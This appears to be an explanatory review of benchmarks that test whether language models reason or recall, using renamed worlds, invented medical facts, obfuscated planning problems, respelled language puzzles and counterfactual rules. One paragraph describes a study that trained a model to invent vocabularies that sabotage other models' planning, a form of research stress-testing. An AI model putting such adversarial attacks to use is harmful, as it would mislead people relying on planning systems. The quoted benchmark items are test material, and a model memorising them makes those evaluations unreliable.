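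When given the right articles, models did slightly better in the invented world than in the real one. Gu and colleagues suggest that in the real world a model's existing knowledge interferes with its reading. The scoring could also contribute, because a model that learned a German emperor's name as Wilhelm loses credit if the article calls him William, while it can only copy an invented emperor's name from the article. Either way, the result rules out the objection that strange names might make text harder to read and so produce a gap unrelated to knowledge.

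A single search raised scores in both worlds but widened the gap between them for every model. This was partly because the search itself worked less well in the invented world, where it put only 45% of the needed articles among its first five results, compared with 56% in the real world. The search system uses language models to index the articles and match them to questions, so unfamiliar names can make it less accurate too. The gap with search therefore reflects the whole system, not just the model that writes the answer. The widening is also partly arithmetic. Without documents, the real-world score was about 20 and the invented-world score was almost zero, so the gap could not exceed about 20. As a share of the real-world score, the invented-world score rose with search from almost nothing to about half.

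Alternating searches with reasoning narrowed the gap. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash improved, with Gemini's invented-world score rising from 17.2 to 38.3. For OpenAI's two open-weight gpt-oss models, the gap narrowed mainly because trouble following the required format lowered their real-world scores.

In the other task, navigation, a model starts on one article and has to reach another by clicking links. One example starts at Geoffrey Hinton and ends at Ryan Reynolds. The model has at most 30 steps, and the shortest route usually takes about five. Six models attempted 1,000 pairs of articles in each world. When they saw only the links, GPT-5-mini had the largest gap, reaching the target 50.8% of the time in the real world and 19.8% in the invented one, a difference of 31.0 points. The smallest gap was 15.4 points, for gpt-oss-20b.

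Showing the models the full text of each page raised their invented-world scores by 9 to 14 points and their real-world scores by less than 6. The gaps narrowed but still ranged from 9.1 to 21.7 points, even though the models now had the same information in both worlds. Their written reasoning suggests that they used prior knowledge of the real world to predict where links led without clicking them. While navigating to the Brussels metropolitan area, one model noted that Ghent is in Belgium and so probably links to pages about Brussels, although no page it had visited mentioned Belgium. GPT-5-mini used information it had not yet seen in 48% of its real-world steps when it was shown only links, and in 35% when it was also shown the page text.

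### Why the invented world needs a real twin

PhantomWiki invents a world with no real counterpart. Its program generates family trees and friendships at random, gives each character a job and a hobby, and writes short articles from templates ("The job of David is a farmer"). It builds questions from a small grammar, and a logic program works out every correct answer. The number of reasoning steps is adjustable. "Who is the nephew of David?" takes two steps because the articles list only close relations, so the model has to find David's siblings and then their sons.

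This design shows the effect of longer chains well. In a universe of 50 people, small enough for all the articles to fit in the prompt, the models of early 2025 were nearly perfect on the easiest questions and got worse with each added step. GPT-4o averaged 50.7 when given worked examples of step-by-step reasoning. But PhantomWiki cannot show whether GPT-4o would have done better on 50 real people whose family relationships it had learned in training.

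A model may fail in an invented world because the reasoning is too hard or because it lacks background knowledge that it normally relies on. GPT-5-mini scored 24.4 in the invented world after a single search, but 90.1 when given the right articles, which shows that it could connect facts from several articles. It scored 49.8 on real-world questions with the same structure, so the questions were much easier under familiar names. Most of the difficulty was in finding the articles, which nobody could have concluded from the invented world alone.

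A success is less ambiguous than a failure, but a test set in an invented world still cannot show how much a model usually relies on what it already knows. Two models might both score 30 in the invented world, while one scores 35 in the real world and the other scores 60. The two would be equally good at handling unfamiliar material, but anyone using them on a company's private documents should expect the second model to fall much further below its real-world score.

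PhantomWiki's simpler design needs no database of real facts, so a model has nothing to recognise, and it can produce a new universe of 100,000 people in about six minutes. Gu and colleagues object that its template sentences are too simple to test reasoning in realistic text. Some evidence suggests that the skill it exercises carries over anyway. Kabra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning*, found that training models on purely fictional data significantly improved their answers on popular real-world question-answering benchmarks.

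Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Twin Worlds*, used renaming to check individual answers. Their system makes three versions of a question and its supporting documents, each with different invented names. It answers each version and then restores the original names in the answers. If at least two of the three agree with the answer to the original question, the system gives that answer; otherwise it declines to answer. On a set of questions whose documents were misleading or did not contain the answer, GPT-5.1 declined 5% of the time when asked directly and 70% with this check. A competing method that checks whether the documents are sufficient did equally well with GPT-5.1 on those questions. However, it also declined half of the questions in the MIRAGE benchmark, while the renaming check declined almost none.

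### Questions about a gland that does not exist

A model can't recall invented facts, but it may still guess well. SynthWorlds avoids this problem by asking for open-ended answers. Most medical tests of language models use multiple-choice questions, and *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues, 2025) examines how models perform on such questions when they can't already know the subject matter.

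A physician wrote a short description of an imaginary organ, the Glianorex, with its hormones, diseases and diagnostic tests. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded this into a textbook of about 35,000 words and wrote four-option questions from it, 488 in all. They also translated the questions into French. The models being tested never saw the textbooks, so they would be expected to guess and score about 25%, but they averaged 63.8%. Two physicians who tried 100 of the questions got 27% each and said they had mostly guessed.

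Griot and colleagues then removed the questions and gave another model, DeepSeek-V3, only the answer options. It chose correctly 46.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% when it had the whole question, so nearly half of its margin over chance could come from the options alone. The options it picked did not differ in length from the rest, so it was not just choosing the longest. Its written reasoning sometimes included claims that highly specific answers tend to be correct in exams, or that one option looked the most like a real exam answer. It also invented facts about the gland and reasoned from real diseases to fictional ones.

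That last habit is harder to dismiss, because a sensible doctor would also think of other autoimmune diseases if a question described one affecting an unknown organ. Griot and colleagues conclude that multiple-choice tests may mainly measure pattern recognition and test-taking skill. Models with higher scores on real medical exam questions also did better on questions about the invented gland, but a general ability to draw inferences from a question would produce the same correlation. The physicians' scores are weak evidence against this explanation, because there were only two physicians and they may have put little effort into questions full of meaningless terms.

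A bigger limitation is that language models wrote the questions. A model takes the correct options from a textbook and makes up the wrong ones, and another model might detect the difference where a physician would not. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) suggests that options written by language models make such shortcuts more common. So the 46.5% may not apply to exams written by people. But the problem also occurs outside machine-written questions. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025), models were given only the options. All twelve beat chance on three popular benchmarks, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on a set of school science questions.

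Balepur and colleagues read 180 written explanations of answers that models gave without seeing the question, to find out how the models chose them. Some relied on crude cues. One question asked which item would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction. Gemini 2.5 Pro saw only the options "car engine", "refrigerator", "frying pan" and "glass bottle", and correctly picked the car engine because it doesn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, the model no longer answered correctly.

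More often the models recalled relevant facts, eliminated false statements, or inferred the question. When a model tried to guess the question for a school science item, its guess matched the real one in 83% of the cases it answered correctly and 9% of those it got wrong. Balepur and colleagues therefore argue that success without the question is not always a flaw in the test or the model. They could not rule out that models remembered some questions from training. Models could not have remembered the gland questions, so those results are useful evidence that the options themselves can give away answers.

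*BenchMarker* (2026) also found that models scored much higher on items they could solve from the options alone than on other items, but slightly lower on items flagged as containing actual shortcuts. A test designer who deletes every question a model can answer from the options alone will remove many easy but sound questions along with the faulty ones.

### What renaming leaves in place

Renaming in SynthWorlds removes knowledge about particular named things and is meant to leave everything else intact. Hospitals in the invented world still have doctors, a parent's parent is still a grandparent, and people are still born before they win prizes. Gu and colleagues keep this common sense on purpose, because reasoning about an unfamiliar place normally depends on it. A small performance gap between the real and invented worlds therefore doesn't prove that a model reasons from the documents alone,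 since it may also use stored knowledge that is equally useful in both.

Replacing the names also leaves the wording of the sentences unchanged. The text says Quor "was born in Myrthwood", a phrasing common in biographies, so a model can answer a question about Quor's birthplace by finding "was born in" and copying the next word. Combining several such answers takes more than phrase matching, but each step may need little else. This kind of pattern matching should work equally well with real and invented names, so the knowledge advantage gap cannot detect it.

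The invented world also keeps the shape of Wikipedia's link network, in which a few hub articles have a great many links and most have only a few. The instructions for the navigation task include advice to look for hubs such as countries. This strategy still works in the invented world if the model can tell which links are countries. A name like "University of Metrovale" identifies a university, but "Lumeria" could be a country, a city or a language until the model reads about it. This ambiguity may explain some of the navigation gap, and why page text helped more in the invented world. Replacing every name with a meaningless string would remove even the hint in "University" without changing the links between articles.

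## Scrambling the symbols while keeping the problem the same

SynthWorlds renamed people and places but kept ordinary words, so a model could still use what it had learned about being born or winning a prize. Obfuscation goes further by replacing a problem's surface form (its words, names and symbols) while keeping the steps needed to solve it. Much of this work uses planning problems, because a program can check every answer and changing the names doesn't change which answers are correct.

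### One action in three vocabularies

Blocksworld is a standard planning exercise in which a hand moves blocks one at a time to build the required stacks. The problem lists the possible actions. For each one, it gives the facts that must hold beforehand and the facts that the action makes true or false. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, gave models the problems in plain English and in two disguises. This is the action of putting block a on block b in all three versions:

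| | Plain | Misleading words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | stack a on b | overcome a from b | `j4gv801gnu2it0yj` a b |
| Must be true first | hand holds a; b is clear | pain a; province b | `a46zhwykn6jvbabk` a; `tv30k33pzoulq16w` b |
| Becomes true | a is on b; a is clear; hand is empty | a craves b; province a; harmony | `b6e9q4r60gagvdcn` a b; `tv30k33pzoulq16w` a; `cql4o62p1yeke3ok` |
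| Becomes false | hand holds a; b is clear | pain a; province b | `a46zhwykn6jvbabk` a; `tv30k33pzoulq16w` b |

Suppose b is on c and the goal is to have c on b. In plain words, the plan is to unstack b from c, put b down, pick up c and stack it on b. With the misleading words, the plan is to feast b from c, succumb b, attack c and overcome c from b. Both plans have the same four steps in the same order.

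A classical planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions from the starting state to the goal. It only checks whether two symbols are identical, so it does equally well whether an action is called "stack" or "overcome". One such planner, Fast Downward, solved all 600 test problems in every version, in about a quarter of a second each. Disguising the names therefore doesn't make the planning problem harder. If a language model scores lower on a disguised version, the drop comes either from the loss of meaningful names or from the burden of handling strange ones, such as copying a 16-character string without a mistake. That burden is a task demand, a difficulty the test adds that isn't part of the ability it is meant to measure.

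### From near-total failure to 231 of 360

Drew McDermott, a planning researcher, created an early disguised domain called Mystery. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) applied the idea to Blocksworld to compare scores with and without the disguise. A few months later, a follow-up with the same title reported that GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 undisguised problems, one problem disguised with misleading words and none disguised with random strings. With a worked example in the prompt, it solved 4.3% of the problems with misleading words and 2% of those with random strings. *PlanBench* (2022), the benchmark that contains these problems, concludes that the scores on the undisguised problems were "more likely due to pattern matching rather than reasoning".

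Larger models did not change this at first. By September 2024, the best ordinary language model, LLaMA 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the plain problems, but no ordinary model reached 5% on those with misleading words. OpenAI's o1-preview, which was trained to reason at length before answering, then solved 97.8% of the plain problems, 52.8% of those with misleading words and 37.3% of those with random strings.

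Valmeekam and colleagues added the random strings in case the misleading words, which were already public, had entered o1-preview's training data. The further drop to 37.3% fits that suspicion but doesn't confirm it, because they also changed the prompt format and random strings are harder to copy than English words. The test was also easy, with at most five blocks and 16 steps. o1-preview solved only 23.6% of 110 plain problems with six to twenty blocks.

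Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp used much larger problems in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025). The 2026 version of their study has 360 newly generated tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Some Blocksworld tasks have hundreds of blocks and need plans of over a thousand steps. In the obfuscated version of each task, they replaced the name of every action, relation and object with a random string. Each model had one attempt per task and no tools, and a separate program checked every plan.

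| Solver | Standard | Obfuscated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −5.7% |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −12.9% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −25.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −40.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |

Scorpion Maidu was the best of the three classical planners in the comparison and had won one of the competition's tracks. It had 30 minutes per task on an ordinary processor, while the language models used far more computing power, so the near-tie is little evidence of which method is more efficient. The result does show that Gemini 3.1 Pro could solve hard planning problems without meaningful names. In 2023, the same kind of renaming had cut GPT-4's success rate to almost zero.

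The 14 lost tasks only partly measure how much Gemini 3.1 Pro relied on names. It wrote much more reasoning on the obfuscated tasks, and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Meaningful names therefore reduced the reasoning it needed, even on tasks it could solve without them. Some of its failures may have come from reaching the token limit, and a higher limit might have narrowed the gap.

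### Recognising a task through its disguise

Corrêa and colleagues also read Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning and found that the model often recognised which domain it had been given. For example, it recognised Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, even though the disguised version had no words for box, push or square. This happened consistently in Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never in Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner. A model that recognises Blocksworld can use strategies it already knows, such as moving every block to the table and then building the required stacks from the bottom. Removing the names in those four domains therefore did not block all the stored knowledge that the names would normally trigger.

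The published results for each domain make it possible to compare the two groups, which have 180 tasks each:

| Model | Four domains Gemini recognised: standard | Obfuscated | Other four domains: standard | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 104 | 97 | 141 | 134 |
| GPT-5 | 73 | 43 | 132 | 109 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50 | 12 | 107 | 81 |

Under obfuscation, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost seven tasks in the domains it recognised and seven in those it didn't. If it had succeeded on obfuscated tasks mainly by recognising them, it should have lost many more in the domains it didn't recognise. Those domains accounted for 134 of its 231 successes on obfuscated tasks, so recognition cannot explain most of them.

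Recognising the domains may still have helped Gemini. GPT-5 lost 41% of its successes in the four domains that Gemini recognised and 17% in the others. DeepSeek-R1 lost 76% and 24%. The disguise hurt both models far more in the domains Gemini recognised, and recognition could be why Gemini avoided that extra loss. Or Gemini may simply be a better planner. Corrêa and colleagues report on recognition only for Gemini, so we can't tell from their results which explanation is right.

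The equal losses are also partly luck. Within the recognised group, Gemini fell from 25 to 18 tasks in Floortile but rose from 30 to 34 in Transport, and with one attempt per task, we should expect scores to vary by a few tasks. A model may also recognise a domain without naming it, so "never" means only that the name never appeared in the reasoning.

Recognizing the original problem can also lower a model's score. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) describes a language model trained on planning problems and then tested on a disguised Blocksworld. The model tended to ignore the new vocabulary and answer with the original action names, often in a sequence that could be carried out in the ordinary Blocksworld. A checker that accepts only the new names would reject such a plan, even if it reached the goal. The rejection would show that the model hadn't used the stated vocabulary, but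 it would be little evidence about whether the model could plan.

### Lost meaning or strange strings

One way to separate the two causes of a drop is to keep the strange words but restore their meaning. Valmeekam and colleagues did this by adding a full translation key to the prompt, explaining, for example, that "province object a" means that nothing is on top of block a. GPT-4 still solved only 10% of the problems, compared with about 35% in plain English. The researchers had expected a much smaller gap if the model could combine reasoning steps, since language models translate well. But the key also adds work, because the model has to translate the problem, plan, and translate the plan back. The result shows that GPT-4 couldn't do all of this reliably, but not which part failed.

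Another approach is to replace the names gradually. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gave Qwen 2.5-72B the same 40 Blocksworld problems with different shares of the action and relation names replaced by meaningless ones.

| Names replaced | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67.5% |
| 25% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% |
| 75% | 37.5% |
| 100% | 40.0% |

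With 40 problems, the margins of error are wide, at 52% to 80% for the plain version and 26% to 55% for the fully renamed one. The results are fairly convincing evidence of an overall fall, but not of the shape of the curve. Qwen kept more of its score than GPT-4 had, though the problems were mostly short, with half of the Blocksworld problems in the pool needing four steps or fewer.

Debnath and colleagues attribute the whole drop to how easily the model can interpret the vocabulary, an explanation that covers both causes. Qwen never refused to answer, and its additional failures were either malformed actions or actions that were impossible at that point in the plan. A malformed action could be a copying or formatting mistake, while an impossible one suggests that the model had lost track of where the blocks were. Separate counts would have helped, because only the impossible actions point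 clearly to worse planning.

The kind of replacement name also matters. Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, used short, tidy symbols, so that `(at dog kitchen)` became `(p2 o1 o3)`. Their models wrote a Python program for each domain instead of writing out plans. Some programs guided a search by estimating how close a situation was to the goal. With symbols in place of words, these programs solved at least three more of the 90 test problems in three of the ten domains, and at least three fewer in two. Programs that chose each action directly did better in one domain and worse in two.

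The result is mixed, and luck probably contributed, since Chen and colleagues kept only the best of several programs for each domain. But it counts against the idea that models can't use a problem description without meaningful words. It also suggests that part of the usual drop comes from models having to copy long strings at every step of a plan, which a program does automatically.

At the other extreme, Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, trained a small language model to invent vocabularies that make other models fail at planning. They rewarded it whenever another model's plan failed and gave it a bonus for names far in meaning from the originals. The resulting vocabularies cut planning success by more than 70%, even on relatively easy tasks, and lowered it more than random replacements did. The tested models still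 showed some understanding of the renamed domains, but their reasoning got worse when they tried to plan.

This result is a useful warning for anyone who lets a language model plan from documents with odd or deliberately confusing names. It is less useful for estimating how much of an ordinary score comes from pattern matching, because Obadinma and Zhu searched for the names that did the most harm. Such names may mislead a model as well as remove the help it gets from familiar ones, so a drop of 70% doesn't mean that 70% of the original success depended on familiar words.

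### Respelling a language

The names in a planning problem are arbitrary, so any consistent replacement works. Language puzzles are harder to disguise because their rules often depend on spelling. Khouja and colleagues built the LingOly-TOO benchmark from 82 UK Linguistics Olympiad problems by respelling the unfamiliar language in each while keeping its grammar. For each problem, experts specified which letter substitutions were allowed, and a program used them to generate up to six versions.

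A Turkish problem shows why this needs an expert. Turkish has a suffix that means "without" or "-less", and its vowel depends on the last vowel of the word before it:

| Last vowel of the word | Suffix | Example |
|---|---|---|
| e or i | -siz | *ev* (house), *evsiz* (homeless) |
| o or u | -suz | *tuz* (salt), *tuzsuz* (saltless) |
| ö or ü | -süz | *göz* (eye), *gözsüz* (eyeless) |
| a or ı | -sız | *tat* (taste), *tatsız* (tasteless) |

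The two vowels in each row share a tongue position and a lip shape, and the suffix takes the vowel that matches, a pattern called vowel harmony. A valid substitution can exchange whole pairs. For example, swapping e with o and i with u turns *evsiz* into *ovsuz* and *tuzsuz* into *tizsiz*, and the suffix vowel still matches the vowel before it. The real disguise changes consonants too.

Swapping only e and a turns *evsiz* into *avsiz* and *tatsız* into *tetsız*. The suffix with i now follows a or i, and the suffix with ı follows e or ı. These groups have no natural basis in sound. In the original puzzle, a solver who had seen only *evsiz* could infer that a word with i takes the same suffix, but seeing only *avsiz* gives no good reason to expect this. If the puzzle relies on that inference, a model that fails the swapped version may still have reasoned well.

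The experts also kept some useful resemblances between words. In a puzzle on Taa, a language of southern Africa, many contestants had started by guessing that *bòkòsè* means "box", so a respelling that hid the loanword would have made the puzzle much harder. Labels such as "Language X" replaced the names of languages and regions that solvers didn't need. Two medallists from the International Linguistics Olympiad checked a sample and confirmed that the same reasoning solved the disguised problems.

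The best models scored about 0.59 on the original problems, where 1 would mean every answer was exactly right. GPT-5 had the top score on the respelled versions, 0.48. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.44 on the respelled problems when it could reason at length and 0.30 when it couldn't. GPT-5 scored 0.81 on the easiest respelled problems but at most 0.31 on the hardest. GPT-5 was clearly working out some of the grammar to score 0.48 with the language disguised, so the results don't show that models only match patterns.

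Khouja and colleagues also report a stricter score that counts only a model's worst result among the versions of each problem, and GPT-5 scored 0.29. They take this as a sign that its reasoning is brittle, which is probably right. But if a model makes occasional random mistakes, its worst result will always be lower than its average. Repeating the same version several times would show how much of the drop in score comes from the spelling.

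To check that the respelling worked, they used the test in which GPT-4o had translated a Welsh sentence without the information needed to solve the puzzle. GPT-4o got 8% of the original questions right and 2% of the respelled ones. Its scores were 7% and 1% after they excluded digits, single characters and yes-or-no answers, which are easier to guess. On these remaining questions, Llama 3.3 70B went from 2% to 1%. The respelling therefore blocked nearly all direct recall, at least for these two models.

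Direct recall is only part of the advantage. A model that knows Finnish can also use that knowledge while working through the full puzzle, for example to choose between two rules that fit the examples equally well. This would help explain why the drops were larger for better-known languages. Scores fell by 0.59 on the Japanese and Finnish problems and by 0.57 on the Italian one. Among the harder problems, the drop was larger for languages with more speakers. The number of speakers is a rough proxy for the amount of training text. Finnish, for example, has only a few million speakers but a great deal of writing online.

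Models that memorised solutions could show the same pattern if puzzles on well-known languages are discussed more often. To test this, Khouja and colleagues obtained five problems from the 2025 competition before they appeared online.

| Model | Original | Respelled | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (with reasoning) | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
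| o3-mini (high reasoning) | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

All four models did worse on the respelled problems, and the drops were similar to those on the older problems. The models couldn't have memorised the solutions, so stored knowledge of the languages is a better explanation. However, five problems is a very small sample, and a difference of 0.02 for o3-mini means little by itself. Unfamiliar spelling may also account for some of the drop, since people did slightly worse on respelled puzzles too. Feeding the text to a model in single characters did not help, though.

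### Proving facts about numbers without their names

*Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers* (Li, 2026) applies obfuscation to mathematical proof using the Natural Number Game, which teaches people to write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Players start with a few assumptions about whole numbers, such as that every number has a successor, and prove familiar facts about addition, multiplication and order. Each proof can use the facts already proved, so a model doesn't need a large library of theorems.

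Li scrambled the names of every definition, operation and theorem in 68 problems from the game. The program replaces each character with probability P = λ^2.5, where λ is a noise level between 0 and 1, and also inserts and deletes some characters. As λ rises, a name like `succ`, for "successor", turns into a meaningless string. About one character in ten changes at λ = 0.4, and every character changes at λ = 1. Five models attempted each problem five times at each of six noise levels.

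The accuracy of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 varied significantly with the noise level, and both did worse on the scrambled problems. For DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which all reason at length, the changes in accuracy were not statistically significant. Li concludes that the reasoning models kept the same accuracy without meaningful names. This goes slightly beyond the evidence, because a small drop could go undetected with only 68 problems, and GPT-5's result was not far from significance (p = 0.086). But the conclusion fits the planning results, in which performance fell much less for the newer reasoning models than for GPT-4 or GPT-4.1.

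All five models took significantly longer on the scrambled problems. Li interprets the delay as the time needed to reconstruct the logic without familiar names. Some of the delay may come from the extra tokens the models have to read and write, since random strings with unusual characters generally break into more tokens. Response time also depends on the provider's servers. Corrêa and colleagues measured the amount of reasoning for Gemini, which is a more direct sign of extra effort.

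Partly scrambled names sometimes hurt performance more than fully scrambled ones. Li suggests that the remaining fragments interfere by triggering familiar associations. If so, more scrambling does not always make a test harder, and testing only one level could mislead researchers.

The game also has the same weakness as the planning tasks. The scrambled system is still ordinary arithmetic, so a model could recognise it from its structure. Li found no case in which a model translated the strings back or mentioned the standard axioms of arithmetic, but as with Gemini's reasoning, this is only evidence about what the models wrote.

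### Rewording that adds steps

Borah, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover*, use "logical obfuscation" for a much broader set of changes. They rewrote questions so that the correct answer should stay the same, and collected 1,108 questions of four types. These are GPT-5's scores without worked examples in the prompt:

| Task | Original | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|
| Logical deduction | 98% | 56% |
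| Family relationships | 52% | 46%, then 45% with a longer chain |
| Number series | 77% | 60% |
| Directions | 64% | 44% |

On the obfuscated questions, GPT-5's score fell by 27% on average, o4-mini's by about 22% and GPT-4o's by 47%. Two students got up to 99% of both the original and the obfuscated questions right. Borah and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on surface patterns.

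But many of these rewrites change more than the surface of the problem. In one direction problem, someone walks 5 km north and 3 km east. The rewritten route is 6 km north, 4 km east, 6 km south, 3 km east, 4 km west and 5 km north. It ends in the same place but takes six moves instead of two. A model with a small chance of error at each move would do worse on the longer route even if it applied the right method throughout. The planning studies avoid this problem because each disguised plan has the same number of steps as the original.

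Some rewrites also change the meaning. "A is the brother of B" becomes "A is the sister-in-law's husband of B". A sister-in-law can be a brother's wife, which gives the intended answer, but she can also be a spouse's sister, and then her husband isn't B's brother. In the deduction task, "Humans are mammals" becomes a sentence that amounts to "It is false that, if anything is not an animal, some human is not a mammal". In standard logic, this also asserts that something other than an animal exists, which the original doesn't. Two annotators had checked the rewrites and agreed almost completely, but these examples suggest that they missed some errors. A theorem prover had verified only the simplified premises, before the obfuscation.

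The number series has the opposite problem, because memory helps with some of its disguises. One version replaces each number with its MD5 hash, a fixed 32-character code. Nobody can practically reason backwards from a hash to its number, so a solver has to remember the hash or compute the hashes of likely numbers and compare. In one case, GPT-5 decoded the hashes, found the rule (each step adds the next square number) and correctly identified the missing term as 31, but then answered 141, the next number after the end of the series. The marking counts this as a failure under obfuscation, although the model had got past the disguise.

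Borah and colleagues also tried to measure memorisation directly in a smaller model, LLaMA 3.1 8B, by looking for text the model predicts unusually well. The method flagged the rewritten family puzzles more strongly than the originals, up to 82% compared with 55% to 60%, which they interpret as greater reliance on memorised patterns. This interpretation is hard to accept because the originals came from public websites and the rewrites were new. The longer versions repeat many of the same kinship words, which could make them more predictable without any memorisation.

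The drop on logical deduction may be too large for flawed questions to explain fully, and models may well struggle with tangled negations. But this benchmark changes many of the problems themselves, mixing new wording with longer reasoning, ambiguity and codes. GPT-5's average fall of 27% on it therefore cannot be compared with its 26% fall on obfuscated planning tasks, which kept the problems identical and changed only the names.

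## Changing a rule of a familiar task

A counterfactual task keeps a problem's familiar words and symbols but changes one of the usual rules, such as the number base in addition, whereas obfuscation replaces the names and keeps the rules. A model with a general method should still succeed when told the new rule, but one that relies on pattern matching will tend to give the answer that is correct under the old rule.

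### Adding in base 9

The 2 in 27 stands for two tens in base 10, the everyday system, and for two nines in base 9, which uses only the digits 0 to 8. To add 27 and 35 in base 10, you add 7 and 5 to get 12, write 2, carry 1, and get 62. In base 9 you carry at nine instead of ten. Seven plus five is one nine with three left over, so you write 3, carry 1, and get 63. Converting to base 10 confirms this, because the two numbers become 25 and 32, and their sum, 57, is six nines and three.

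A wrong answer can show which rule the model used.

| Answer | Probable method |
|---|---|
| 63 | Added correctly in base 9 |
| 62 | Added in base 10 |
| 57 | Converted to base 10, added, and forgot to convert back |
| 53 | Added in base 9 but forgot the carry |

Only an answer of 62 suggests that the model fell back on the old rule. A model that answers 57 or 53 tried to follow the new rule but made a mistake.

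Some sums have the same answer in base 9 and base 10. For example, 21 + 34 is 55 in both, because neither column reaches nine. This is true of about 24% of pairs of two-digit base-9 numbers, so a model that always added in base 10 would still get that share of randomly drawn sums right.

### Eleven familiar tasks with one rule changed

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) gave four models eleven tasks, each in a usual and a changed version. One task was addition, with base 9 as the changed version. An early Claude model got 99.8% of the sums right in base 10 and 0.2% in base 9, which suggests that the researchers avoided sums with the same answer in both bases. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on six of the tasks when prompted to think step by step.

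| Task | Changed rule | Usual (%) | Changed (%) | Check (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Predicting a Python program's output | Lists count from 1, not 0 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Logical deduction | Premises defy common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |
| Locating objects on a grid | North and south swapped | 98.0 | 71.0 | 100.0 |
| Judging whether chess openings are legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100.0 |
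| Completing a set in the card game SET | One matching rule inverted | 100.0 | 61.0 | 96.0 |

The last column reports a comprehension check, a much simpler question that a model can answer only if it has understood the changed rule. For addition, the check asks which number comes next, such as 20 after 18 in base 9. GPT-4 passed 90% of these checks, so misunderstanding the rule probably explains only a small part of its 60-point performance gap. Claude passed fewer than half of its base-9 checks, so its failures at addition are harder to interpret.

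In the chess test, GPT-4 always gave the correct starting squares for the knights and bishops under the new rule, but when it had to apply that rule over four moves, it judged the openings barely better than chance.

Stronger models generally scored higher on both the usual and changed versions, and harder problems lowered both scores. With four-digit numbers, GPT-4's accuracy fell to 83.4% in base 10 and 14.6% in base 9. In one exception, when the researchers rotated the grid by 180 degrees, GPT-4's score fell from 98% to 9%, while the score of PaLM-2, a weaker Google model, rose from 84% to 91%.

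Wu and colleagues take the correlation as a sign that some reasoning carries over to the changed rules, and conclude that reasoning and reciting can "co-exist in a continuum". The conclusion is reasonable, but the correlation is weak evidence for it, because any method is more likely to go wrong on longer sums. GPT-4's score of 38.6% in base 9 is better evidence, because a model that had only memorised base-10 sums would have scored close to zero.

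### The dispute over altered alphabets

In 2023, the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat university students on several kinds of analogy. In one kind, the solver is told that *abcd* becomes *abce* and must say what *ijkl* becomes. Most people answer *ijkm*, replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet.

In *Response*, Hodel and West (2023) challenged the finding by shuffling the alphabet and asking for larger steps. One of their alphabets contains the runs *k w b f z t* and *q a h v g m*. If *qahv* becomes *qahm*, the last letter has moved two places, from *v* past *g* to *m*. The same change turns *kwbf* into *kwbt*. GPT-3 and GPT-4 did worse on problems like these.

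*Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) reports a larger comparison, with 263 people and three GPT models. Lewis and Mitchell reordered 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols such as punctuation marks. On the simplest problems, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did sharply worse with the altered ones. Across all alphabets, people averaged 75% on these problems and GPT-4 45%. The models usually passed comprehension checks that asked for the next or previous letter. Lewis and Mitchell conclude that the models lack the robustness of human analogy-making. The contrast was weaker on harder problems, which people also found difficult.

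Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the models were bad at counting, not at analogies. To find the interval between *v* and *m*, a solver must work out their positions in an unfamiliar list. When GPT-4 could write and run code, it used it to look up these positions and did about as well as people. Its error counts imply that it solved 40 of 60 problems with a step of one and 30 of 60 with a step of two.

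The comparison with and without code was not a fair test of the counting explanation. Without code, the prompt told GPT-4 to give only the answer. With code, GPT-4 could also reason at length before answering, and it usually did, so either the code or the written reasoning could have produced the improvement. Some direct evidence does support the counting explanation. On ten two-step problems of one type, GPT-4 used code to measure the interval only once, and that was the only problem it got right.

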